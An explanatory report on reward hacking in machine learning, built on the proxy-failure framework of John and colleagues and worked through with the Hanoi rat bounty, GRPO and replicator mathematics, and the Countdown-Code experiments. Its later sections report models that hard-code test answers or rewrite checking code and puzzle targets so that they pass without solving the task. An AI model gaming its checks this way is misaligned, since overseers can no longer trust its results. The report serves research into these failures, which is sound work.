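# Reward hacking in machine learning and the two conditions for proxy failure

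## What are the two conditions for proxy failure, and what is reward hacking?

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system earns a high score on its training measure through behaviour that its designers did not want. Engineers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train the system on something countable, such as the number of tests a program passes. The count can rise while the quality they cared about does not. Similar failures occur in schools, central banks and animal courtship. Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target.

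In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argued that all these cases share one mechanism, which they named proxy failure. They set out two conditions that push a system towards it. Their first example is a public health campaign in colonial Hanoi.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that ships and trains from southern China would bring bubonic plague to the city, where brown rats had already colonised the new sewers. In April they announced a bounty on dead rats. The historian Michael Vann found the daily tallies in a French archive. *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) reports 500 rats on the first day, 700 on the second, and over 20,000 on one later day. The officials did not want thousands of corpses, so they paid about a cent for each tail. After about three months they noticed tailless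 rats outside the city, and then found that people in suburban villages were farming rats for the bounty. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the farmers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed more, and that smugglers brought in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

John and colleagues add that the rat population surged when the programme ended, because people released their now worthless rats. Vann's account to Gilbert doesn't include this surge, but the example doesn't depend on it, because the number of tails had already stopped tracking the number of rats Hanoi was losing.

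John and colleagues describe every case of this kind with four terms. The regulator is the part of the system that pursues a goal by giving feedback to others, here the colonial government. The goal is the state that the regulator seeks, here fewer rats. The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, here the people who brought in tails. The proxy is the output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, here the tails themselves. They apply the same terms to systems without humans, such as sexual selection, in which peahens are the regulator, peacocks are the agents, and plumage is a proxy for the quality of offspring. An agent needs only to be susceptible to feedback and to have more than one way of producing the proxy, so it can lack awareness and a plan.

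Assigning the four terms takes some judgement. The officials wanted fewer rats because they wanted to prevent plague, so the rat population was itself a proxy. Twenty published commentaries on the paper raised several disputes of this sort. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* that proxy failure always depends on a specific assignment of regulator, goal and agent. A claim that a measure has failed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose goal the measure was meant to serve.

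John and colleagues give three reasons why a regulator usually cannot reward the goal itself. First, it often cannot observe the goal. Nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats, and a census would not have shown which resident deserved the money. Second, it cannot foresee everything that agents might do. Third, it has to rank agents or options consistently, which in practice means reducing everything to one number. Many measurements can feed into that number, but the feedback still depends on the total. Rewards in machine learning are also single numbers of this kind.

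### The two conditions

The first condition is regulatory feedback. The regulator must reward or select agents based on the proxy, and this feedback must have consequences for them. If an official had counted rat tails but paid nothing for them, nobody would have had a reason to farm rats. John and colleagues note that many writers on the subject stress that the pressure is stronger when an agent has more to gain or lose by the proxy.

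The second condition is that the system must be "sufficiently complex", a phrase John and colleagues use in a narrower sense than usual. They mean that there must be many causal pathways to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal, or pathways to the goal that are partly independent of the proxy. This can be called path multiplicity, though they don't use that term. A fairly simple system can meet the condition if it has a few easy ways to reach the proxy without going through the goal, whereas an intricate system would not meet it if every route to the proxy ran through the goal.

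Their causal diagram sorts the routes into three groups:

- c1: causes of the goal alone. Blocking the pipes through which rats entered houses and sewers might have reduced their numbers, but it would have produced no tails.
- c2: causes of both goal and proxy. A hunter who killed a sewer rat and handed in its tail did what the officials had in mind.
- c3: causes of the proxy alone. Smuggling a rat in from the countryside produced a tail and left Hanoi's own rats where they were.

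The regulator pays for the proxy to encourage c2, but the payment rewards c3 equally well, so behaviour shifts towards whichever takes less effort. Suppose a family could catch five rats a day in the sewers or crop fifty tails a day from rats kept in a pen. The pen pays ten times as much, so the family has no financial reason to go down the sewer again. People may also do less c1 work, because it takes time and pays nothing. Hanoi was worse than the basic diagram suggests. Breeding rats added to the population that the officials wanted to reduce, so John and colleagues remark that an accurate diagram would need an extra arrow from the proxy to the goal, marked as harmful.

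Proxy failure requires both conditions. Without feedback, nothing draws agents into the c3 routes, even though those routes exist. If there are no c3 routes, raising the proxy also raises the goal.

Proxy failure can occur without cunning agents. John and colleagues argue that even when agents are passive and variation is random, a system will sooner or later find whatever produces the proxy most efficiently, regardless of the effect on the goal. Actions that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort than those that also serve the goal. Optimization also changes the conditions in which the proxy has to work. A regulator picks a measure that tracks the goal under the conditions it knows about, but in Hanoi the bounty created a rat-farming industry that was not part of those conditions.

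John and colleagues claim that the two conditions create pressure toward proxy failure, but they say explicitly that this pressure does not guarantee it. Other forces can counteract the pressure, for instance when a physical link between proxy and goal makes the proxy impossible to fake. The term "proxy failure", which they chose by analogy with "market failure", covers partial as well as total divergence of the proxy from the goal.

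John and colleagues are even more tentative about the second condition. They posit that the greater a system's causal complexity, the less likely it is that optimizing the proxy and optimizing the goal coincide, but say this hypothesis "remains to be rigorously tested". Their reasons are general and show only that the hypothesis is plausible. Complex systems have more ways to go wrong, and a regulator finds it harder to trace every action to its consequences. Such systems also tend to produce unstable, nonlinear relations with more extreme outcomes, which raises the chance that some action boosts the proxy very efficiently and does great damage to the goal. John and colleagues also concede that they do not know what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like.

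The hypothesis is also easy to apply circularly. After a failure, anyone can point to the route the agents took and conclude that the system had independent paths. Used this way, the second condition fits every case and so cannot predict any. A real test has to identify the paths, or vary their number, before anyone knows the outcome. This is hard to do with rat bounties, but machine learning researchers can run the same training twice, once with a loophole open and once with it closed. John and colleagues say that AI seems to be "an ideal microcosm" for studying Goodhart's law.

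Their 2024 reply distinguishes closed from open failure. In closed proxy failure, the proxy gets worse because agents optimize it, while in open proxy failure, it is poor for reasons unrelated to optimization. As one open case, Braganza and colleagues discuss using public appearances and social media attention to measure what universities contribute to society. These counts may measure that contribution poorly even if no academic tries to raise them. The original paper defined proxy failure as the closed kind only, and this report uses the term in the same way.

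The remedy depends on whether the failure is open or closed, because relying more heavily on the proxy may still do some good under open failure but tends to make things worse under closed failure. Telling them apart is not always easy, and Braganza and colleagues show that a small change in how one states the goal can move an example from one class to the other. In principle, a comparison over time can distinguish them. If the proxy tracked the goal acceptably before anyone optimized it and less well afterwards, the failure is closed.

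### How a model learns from reward

Most of the relevant systems are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. In its terms, a language model is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and the policy p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the response.

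Training changes the parameters by gradient descent. The engineer writes down a quantity to minimize, such as the model's error. The computer works out how that quantity would change if each parameter moved slightly (the list of these slopes is the gradient), moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning the quantity of interest is the average reward, which should go up, so the steps run uphill. The usual estimate of the slope is

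gradient of average reward = average of [(r − b) × gradient of log p(y | x)]

where b is a baseline that makes the estimate less noisy. In the version used by *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Say a model writes four programs for one task and only one of them passes the check. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The successful program gets a weight of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25, and the step makes the first more probable and the rest less so. The formula contains the score and the probability of the response. It has no term for how the program came to pass.

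The same paper assumes that there is a true reward that captures what the designers want, but that they can't access it and must train on a proxy reward. Two kinds of proxy are common.

One proxy is a learned reward model, a second neural network that imitates human judgement. People pick the better of two responses, and the network learns to give that response the higher score. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. Training a language model against such a network is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

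The other kind is an automatic verifier, such as the answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests listed in *Sparsity Curse* (2026). The most familiar executable test is the unit test, a short piece of code that runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the correct output. A verifier often gives just 1 or 0. Theoretical work sometimes assumes that this verdict is perfect. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if and only if the response is correct. Under that assumption, only a correct response can earn the reward, so c3 is empty. A real test suite gives 1 if and only if the tests pass, which is a weaker condition than correctness.

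One more tool is needed, a way to measure how far training has moved a policy. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy p and a reference policy q, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all responses y of p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy assigns more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely have given. For example, a model with only two possible responses might give the second one 1% of the time before training and 50% of the time afterwards. With natural logarithms, the divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.64, so the measure is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance", as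 the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Researchers use KL divergence to measure optimization pressure, and engineers use it to limit that pressure. Engineers do this by maximizing the average reward minus β times the divergence, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains that without this penalty, a policy may exploit the learned reward model's errors. Most RLHF systems include the penalty, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that some recent work leaves it out.

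### Reward hacking

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts the policy's probability towards outputs that maximize the proxy reward while degrading the true one.

Suppose a designer wants a program that returns the nth prime number for any n, and three unit tests check the first, fifth and tenth primes. A model can write an algorithm that finds primes, or it can write a program that returns 2 for an input of 1, 11 for 5 and 29 for 10, and nothing useful for any other input. Both programs pass every test and earn a reward of 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists such hard-coded solutions among the known behaviours of language models.

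In the causal diagram, the goal is a general program and the proxy is the test result. Writing a real algorithm belongs to c2 because it serves both. Hard-coding three answers belongs to c3. Making the code readable for the next programmer belongs to c1, if readability is part of what the designer wants, because no test detects it. The example also shows why reward hacking counts as closed failure. Passing three tests is decent evidence that a program works when its author was honestly trying to find primes, but it stops being good evidence once training has favoured whatever passes.

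Authors use these terms differently. Wang and colleagues treat "specification gaming", "reward gaming" and several other labels as synonyms or closely related terms. They also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimizing the proxy lower the expected true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes reward gaming, which is any unintended way of increasing reward, from "Goodharting", the special case in which optimization first improves behaviour and then, beyond some threshold, makes it worse. This report uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense, which includes programs that earn the reward without serving the goal, whether or not optimization improved behaviour first.

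### What John and colleagues wrote about AI

Their paper includes a long table of examples from many fields, each broken down into goal, proxy, agents and regulator. Four of the rows are listed under AI.

| Example | Goal | Proxy | Agents | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical optimization | Success in an ethical way | Objective function | Potential strategies | AI architecture |
| Reward tampering | Arbitrary AI goal | Objective function | Potential outcomes | AI architecture |
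| Social media | Entertainment, for example | Number of clicks, time on platform | Content, such as videos | Social media corporation |
| Search engine optimization | Search relevance | Search algorithm | Websites | Search engine provider |

The last two rows describe markets that run on algorithms. A search company ranks websites, and website owners adapt. Only the first two rows describe what happens inside a learning system, and John and colleagues think they mainly show that proxy failure can occur without anyone gaming the measure on purpose.

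The paper calls a full analysis of AI "beyond the scope of the present paper" and refers readers to the specialist literature. This leaves some points in the first two rows unclear. "Architecture" in machine learning normally means the layout of a network, but rewards come from the training procedure. It is also not obvious that a strategy that is so far only possible can be an agent in the same sense as a rat catcher.

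## How does training act as regulatory feedback?

In machine learning, training supplies the regulatory feedback that the first condition requires. Engineers choose the proxy, and the training procedure repeatedly scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters using only that proxy.

### One training step

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a single update of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models against verifiers. It has four steps:

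1. Sampling: the model writes several responses to the same prompt, each drawn at random from its current policy.
2. Scoring: a program or a reward model gives each response a number.
3. Normalization: the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Update: a gradient step makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

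The only change from the earlier example, where one of four programs passes, is dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation in that example is about 0.43, so the weights of +0.75 and −0.25 become advantages of about +1.7 and −0.6.

In the Hanoi example, sampling corresponds to residents trying different ways to get tails, scoring to the official's count, and the update to the payment. The payment worked through people's expectations, because a family had to hear about the bounty and decide that a rat pen was worth building. An update changes the model's probabilities directly, so it works even if the model has no information about the scoring. Scores that an engineer records but never uses in an update are like a tail count without a bounty, unless they reach the model another way, such as through its prompt. John and colleagues' point about stakes also applies to training.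 A model has no income to lose, but larger or more numerous updates change its policy more.

Unlike the Hanoi bounty, which paid a fixed price per tail, GRPO rewards a response only for doing better than others in its group. If all four programs pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that such groups produce no gradient and are common even with a correct verifier. So if a model hard-codes its answers every time and always passes, the reward no longer pushes it in any direction, including back towards honest programs.

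The same paper points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong responses that pass (false positives). Earlier theoretical work had shown, under idealized assumptions, that GRPO raises a model's probability of success above that of its reference policy. The proof holds for any reward of 1 or 0, so "success" means only that the verifier accepted the response.

### Selection among outputs

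An invented example with three kinds of output shows what many such updates do. Take a coding task on which the untrained model behaves as follows:

- It writes an honest solution 30% of the time. This always has a goal value of 1, but its average reward is only 0.8, because a correct program sometimes runs past the time limit.
- It writes a failed attempt 69% of the time, with a reward of 0 and a goal value of 0.
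- It writes an exploit 1% of the time. The exploit always passes, so its reward is 1, but it is useless and has a goal value of 0.

The average reward at the start is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.25.

Biologists have a standard equation for how the shares of competing types change in a population, called the replicator equation. If p_i is the share of type i, r_i is its payoff and r̄ is the average payoff, then

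rate of change of p_i = p_i × (r_i − r̄)

A type spreads when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average. Here, the types are outputs and the payoff is reward. The exploit starts with the highest relative growth rate, 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the honest solution and −0.25 for the failed attempt. But the exploit starts at only 1% of outputs, so the honest solution gains far more in absolute terms.

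For a simple enough policy, reinforcement learning by natural gradient ascent follows the replicator equation exactly. A language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If each output had its own freely adjustable logit, the slope of the average reward with respect to logit i would be p_i × (r_i − r̄). Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope. Natural gradient ascent first corrects for how much a change in the logits alters the probabilities, using a matrix called the Fisher information. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that this correction cancels the factor p_i. Each logit then rises at the rate r_i, apart from a shared constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, so the probabilities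 obey the replicator equation.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, used this link to design a training algorithm. They changed one line of the ordinary method so that the update skips the gradient through the softmax. They proved that this is equivalent to applying a natural gradient at the policy's output and an ordinary gradient to the rest of the network. They also showed that in ordinary training, the leftover factor p_i makes an already rare output gain probability very slowly. In their example, a player wins a round by matching an opponent's coin, and the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the ordinary method had made tails so improbable that it was slow to recover. Adding a third action that always loses made the problem much worse.

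This matters for exploits because they usually start out rare. In the coding example, the ordinary method at first raises the honest solution's logit at a rate of 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 and the exploit's at 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, which is 22 times slower. The natural gradient raises the exploit's logit faster than the honest solution's from the start. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, both methods eventually concentrate probability on the same set of options. The ordinary method can therefore delay an exploit considerably, but it doesn't remove the incentive for it.

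Training real language models resembles selection in this sense, but it doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for GRPO that they call a "replicator-skeleton", in which the speed of change depends on the square of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a bad response. The square again makes rare options slow to spread. Unlike separate logits, a neural network's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one hard-coded program more probable may do the same for similar programs that the model has not yet written.

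### The covariance identity

If the rewards stay fixed, the effect of many updates has a simple form. Hennes and colleagues show that under the replicator-style update, an output's logit after many rounds is just the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the step size. If β stands for the total of the step sizes and π_0 for the starting policy, the trained policy is

π_β(y) = π_0(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

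where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt, and β measures optimization pressure. The formula also gives the best possible policy under a KL penalty. The weight of that penalty, for which engineers use the same letter, is the reciprocal of the β used here, so a light penalty means high pressure.

The effect on the goal follows in two steps. First, differentiating the logarithm of the formula shows that the log-probability of each output changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the average reward under π_β. This is the replicator equation again, with β as time. Second, the expected goal value is the sum of g(y) × π_β(y) over all outputs, so its rate of change is

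d E[g] / dβ = sum of g(y) × π_β(y) × (r(y) − r̄) = E[r g] − E[r] E[g] = Cov(r, g)

The covariance is positive if outputs with above-average reward also tend to have above-average goal value, and negative if they tend to have below-average goal value. More pressure therefore raises the expected goal value as long as reward and goal value are positively correlated among the outputs the model currently produces, and lowers it once they are negatively correlated. Replacing g with r gives the rate at which the expected reward changes, which equals the variance of the reward. Since a variance is never negative, more pressure never lowers the expected proxy reward.

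The coding example goes through both phases:

| Pressure β | Honest solution (= expected goal) | Failed attempt | Exploit | Average reward | Cov(r, g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.25 | +0.165 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.56 | +0.158 |
| 5.6 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.031 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.65 | 0.93 | −0.046 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.000 | 0.93 | 0.99 | −0.013 |

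At first, the honest solution competes mainly with failed attempts, so it earns more than the average reward and becomes more common. By the time β reaches 5.6, the failed attempts are nearly gone and the average reward has reached 0.8, exactly what the honest solution earns. From then on, the honest solution earns less than average, so the same update that made it more common now makes it rarer. An engineer who saw only the average reward would see steady improvement throughout. Researchers have measured curves with this rise and fall in trained models, although the identity alone doesn't establish that real training must produce them.

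Without the exploit, the expected goal rises towards 1, passing 0.999 by β = 10. The feedback is the same, but the only way to get the reward is to serve the goal. In this small model, proxy failure needs both of John and colleagues' conditions.

Making the exploit rarer only delays the failure. If its starting probability is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the peak moves from β ≈ 5.6 to β ≈ 14.8, and the expected goal at the peak is above 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability moves the peak by only about 2.3. The decline after the peak is also slower. The exploit overtakes the honest solution at β ≈ 63, compared with β ≈ 17 in the original example. In practice a delay may be enough, because training ends. A model that produces an exploit once in a million responses may never produce it in a run of a hundred thousand, in which case training never rewards it. Rad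 and colleagues note that an option with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero however long training lasts.

The exploit's advantage also depends on the honest solution sometimes failing. If both always passed, the tilt would keep them at their original ratio of 30 to 1 as the failures disappeared, and the expected goal would settle at about 0.97. In Hanoi, farmed tails had an advantage because they took less work. A model gains nothing from doing less work unless the reward penalizes long responses, so an exploit becomes more likely relative to an honest solution only if it earns more on average. The pressure toward exploits should therefore be strongest on tasks where honest attempts often fail.

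Evolutionary biologists use a more general version of this identity, the Price equation. In it, the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between the trait and fitness plus the fitness-weighted average change in the trait itself. Here the trait is an output's goal value. Each output's goal value is fixed, so only the covariance remains. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that the equation covers most learning algorithms but stresses that it is only a notation for describing change. The covariance identity likewise cannot predict the sign of the covariance, which depends on what outputs the model can produce and how the proxy scores them.

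### Can a noisy verifier still teach the right thing?

Rad and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar mathematics. They asked whether a verifier's errors only slow learning or also change its final result. In their theory, this depends on Youden's index, J, which is the share of correct responses that pass minus the share of incorrect responses that pass. If J is above zero, the model eventually gives only correct answers, and the errors affect only how long this takes. If J is below zero, accuracy falls to zero.

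To test this, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the rewards at different rates. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as they had predicted.

The coding example seems to contradict them. At the start, 80% of honest solutions pass and only about 1.4% of wrong responses do (0.01 out of 0.70), so J is 0.79 and the verifier should be safe by their theory. The results differ because their noise model gives all wrong responses the same chance of passing, whereas in the example one kind always passes and the other never does. Training removes the failed attempts and keeps the exploits, so the share of wrong responses that pass keeps rising. At the peak it reaches 80%, the same as for honest solutions, and J is zero. By β = 20 it is almost 100%, and J is about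 −0.2.

The two accounts agree if J can change during training. When an output's goal value is either 1 or 0, the covariance equals q(1 − q) × J, where q is the share of correct outputs, so the covariance and J always have the same sign. Rad and colleagues mention that the error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment. An engineer who measures a verifier's error rate on an untrained model's outputs may therefore greatly underestimate the danger. Training can select for a repeatable exploit, but random errors of the kind Rad and colleagues injected give it nothing consistent to select.

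### What is the agent?

John and colleagues count anything as an agent if it undergoes competition, selection or reinforcement on the proxy and has several ways of producing the proxy. In a training run, an output, a setting of the parameters, or the model as a whole could fit this description.

Outputs fit the mathematics best because they compete for probability in the replicator equation. They are also close to the "potential strategies" that John and colleagues list as agents in one of their AI examples. Similarly, in their account of addiction, the agents are the brain's representations of possible actions, which compete for strength, and dopamine is the proxy that selects among them. However, a single output, such as one particular program, has only one way of earning its score, so it lacks the variety that the definition requires.

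The case for parameter settings comes from evolution. An evolutionary algorithm can make many slightly different copies of a network and keep the ones that score best, so each setting of the parameters is like an organism. Gradient descent looks quite different because it changes one network step by step instead of choosing from a population.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that the two methods differ less than they appear to. They repeatedly made small random changes to all the parameters of a single network. They always kept a change that reduced the network's error, and kept one that increased it with a probability that fell as the increase grew. They proved that, for very small changes, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise that averages out over many runs. In simulations, the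 match also held for changes of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. They conclude that "a population of individuals is not required". The result covers only this simplest kind of evolution. More complex schemes with many interacting networks do not reduce to plain gradient descent.

Frank makes a related argument in the other direction, starting from a population of parameter settings and letting them bunch more and more tightly around their average. In the limit, the statistical relation between parameters and fitness becomes an ordinary gradient, and the population becomes a single network. These results show that selection and gradient descent can produce the same movement, but not that gradient descent compares rival networks.

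The third candidate, the model (more exactly, its policy), best fits John and colleagues' definition of an agent. It has many ways of earning reward, and feedback changes which of them it uses. It is more like one rat catcher who gradually changes habits than a population in which some rat catchers go out of business. The definition covers this case because it mentions reinforcement as well as selection. The policy's outputs are then the actions that fall into the groups c1, c2 and c3. None of the machine learning papers discussed here uses John and colleagues' four roles, so this assignment is an inference from their definitions. The calculations above come out the same whether outputs are described as competing or a policy as shifting from one output to another.

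Engineers can still select among a population of whole policies at another level, by training several models and releasing the one that scores highest on the proxy. John and colleagues allow for such nesting, in which a regulator at one level is an agent at another.

### Does the model have to want reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning shouldn't be expected to produce "reward optimizers" by default. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather receive the reward and no pizza than eat the pizza and receive no reward. Turner's reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may be about pizza. A later note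 limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not learn a model of the world to plan with.

The update formula supports part of this. Reward enters only as a multiplier on the gradient, and in the standard setup it isn't part of the model's input. A policy can therefore learn to hard-code test answers because hard-coding was reinforced, without representing reward at all. But the formula doesn't rule out a policy that does optimize for reward, because such a policy would also score well and training would reinforce it.

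Critics have pressed this second point. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. There are two reasons to take this view seriously. A simple training method can produce a network that does its own planning, and it may plan for reward. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this exposure makes reward-seeking more likely than it seemed in 2022, but maintains that reward is not by definition a system's aim.

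Theories of natural minds face a similar tension. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx asks what the reward function of reinforcement learning corresponds to in people, and finds two opposing demands. Reward should be simple enough to match innate signals if it is to serve as an update signal, but it should be something of basic value to the agent if it is to serve as an optimization target. Turner in effect argues that a signal can meet the first demand without meeting the second.

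Proxy failure can occur without a model aiming at reward. In John and colleagues' account, agents either pursue the proxy or undergo selection on it, and the covariance identity contains no term for a policy's aim. So Turner's argument, if correct, is no reason to expect less reward hacking. It matters more for predicting how a model will behave after a change in what earns reward. Suppose a model that has learned to hard-code answers is credibly told that hard-coded programs will now earn nothing. A model that aims at reward should stop at once, whereas one with a reinforced habit might continue until further training removed it.

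### Clever agents and deliberate misreading

Two commentaries on John and colleagues' paper put more weight on the agent's mind. Moldoveanu (2024), in *Regulator and agent sophistication as an explanation-generating engine for proxy failure dynamics*, argues that agents tend to outsmart regulators because regulators hire them for their expertise. One example is a salesperson who earns 10% commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. A salesperson who sells $4 million in a year earns $400,000 by spreading the sales evenly across quarters, but $650,000 by closing them all in one quarter. The company then pays more for the same sales and has less stable revenue.

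Moldoveanu distinguishes two advantages an agent may have over its regulator. Informational sophistication means noticing and remembering more. For example, an expert whose pay depends on accurate forecasts can define the events so loosely that the forecasts come true without being useful. Computational sophistication means thinking further ahead and acting faster, so that each time the regulator repairs the scheme, the agent has already worked out its next move. Regulators can respond by hiring former agents, giving agents a share in the business or bringing in outside experts, but Moldoveanu considers none of these safe against a sufficiently clever agent.

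Braganza and colleagues replied that such gaps are probably common and worth studying, especially in economics. But they repeated the original paper's point that agents "do not need to be sophisticated at all" for a proxy to fail, and added that sophistication can also reduce the problem, as when athletes' organizations agree to ban doping.

The coding example supports the reply, since the exploit spreads there without any cunning. But the example assumes a starting probability for the exploit, and a model's sophistication could affect that probability. A model that understands how a test suite works may write an exploit once in a hundred attempts, while a weaker model would do so once in a million or never. On this reading, Moldoveanu's argument is about which paths an agent can find, so it fits the second condition better than the first.

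Ullman and Bridgers (2024), in *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses*, raise a different objection. They think John and colleagues' framework leaves out agents who understand a request and misread it on purpose. A tenant whose landlord asks for "some weeding" pulls out three weeds and stops. A child whose parent says to put the tablet down lays it on a table and keeps watching. In each case the goal is simple enough to convey, and no number stands in for it. People constantly work out what others mean from imprecise words, and the tenant and the child did too, but they ignored what they understood. By the same reasoning, anyone in Hanoi could have inferred from "bring me rat tails" that the officials wanted fewer rats.

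They contrast this with most machines, which don't infer the purpose behind a loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. An engineer who reads the function infers its purpose automatically, and so may not notice that it specifies something else. The remedies therefore differ. Adding caveats doesn't stop a determined genie, because each one offers a new loophole. Saying "you know what I mean" may work on a child, but it wouldn't help with a machine that simply optimizes its loss function.

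Braganza and colleagues agreed that appealing to common ground can help where deliberate misunderstanding is the cause, but they were reluctant to count utterances as proxies. They consider the single number central to how feedback amplifies a behaviour, and restricting proxies to single numbers lets researchers connect proxy failure to the mathematics of optimization.

The contrast that Ullman and Bridgers drew is less clear for language models, because the prompt is an utterance and the reward is a number. A model can now infer a good deal about what a user wants, and some models exploit a test even though they can describe what the user intended. Feedback can produce this behaviour without any wish to misread, although it may look like the tenant's. Explaining the tests' purpose in the prompt may change which programs the model writes, but the training update still depends only on which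 programs pass.

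## What gives a model more than one path to its reward?

John and colleagues' second condition requires several causal paths to the proxy, some of them partly independent of the goal. In machine learning, an exploit may be missing because the model is incapable of it, the task offers no opportunity for it, or the model never finds it during training.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment that helps distinguish these cases. A model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It works with two files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other containing the code that checks the answer. The model can solve the puzzle, but it can also change the target to an easier one, change the numbers, or rewrite the check so that it always passes.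 The training reward depends on whether the check passes, with a small addition for correct formatting. The researchers separately compared each answer with the original puzzle, and counted a response as a hack if it passed the check without solving that puzzle.

### Representable, afforded and reachable paths

A path is representable if the model would follow it under some setting of its parameters. Policy expressivity determines which paths are representable. For example, rewriting a test is not representable for a network that can't write working code under any setting. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that a network's architecture defines the set of functions it can compute, while the starting point, the optimizer and the stopping rule influence which of them training is likely to produce.

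A path is available if the environment contains the actions and states it requires, so a richer environment can offer more paths. Making the checking file read-only would remove one exploit from Countdown-Code, but the model could still change the target in the other file.

A path is reachable if training can find it from where the model starts. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, and all eight could edit both files throughout training. Only two learned to exploit this access, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

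The researchers then changed the starting point by first training the models on example solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 15,600, keeping every one that passed the check. About 1.2% were hacks, because the stronger model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. After this training, the six models still almost never hacked, but reinforcement learning now affected several of them differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96.3% of its responses. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn the exploit, and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%.

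A further experiment suggests that Llama-3.2-3B could represent the exploit from the start. Given 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, its hacking rate rose to about 80% after reinforcement learning in all three cases, and it rose sooner when the share of hacks was larger. The examples may have taught the model something as well as making the exploit more likely, but writing code that always returns "True" takes little skill. More plausibly, the exploit had been too rare for training to reinforce.

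Simple probability shows how a rare exploit can escape training. If a model produces an exploit with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at one in a million and k at 100,000, the chance is about 10%. With p at one in ten thousand, it is over 99.99%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the same point about correct answers, many of which are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling". A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so knowing that an exploit is possible does little to help an engineer predict whether training will find it.

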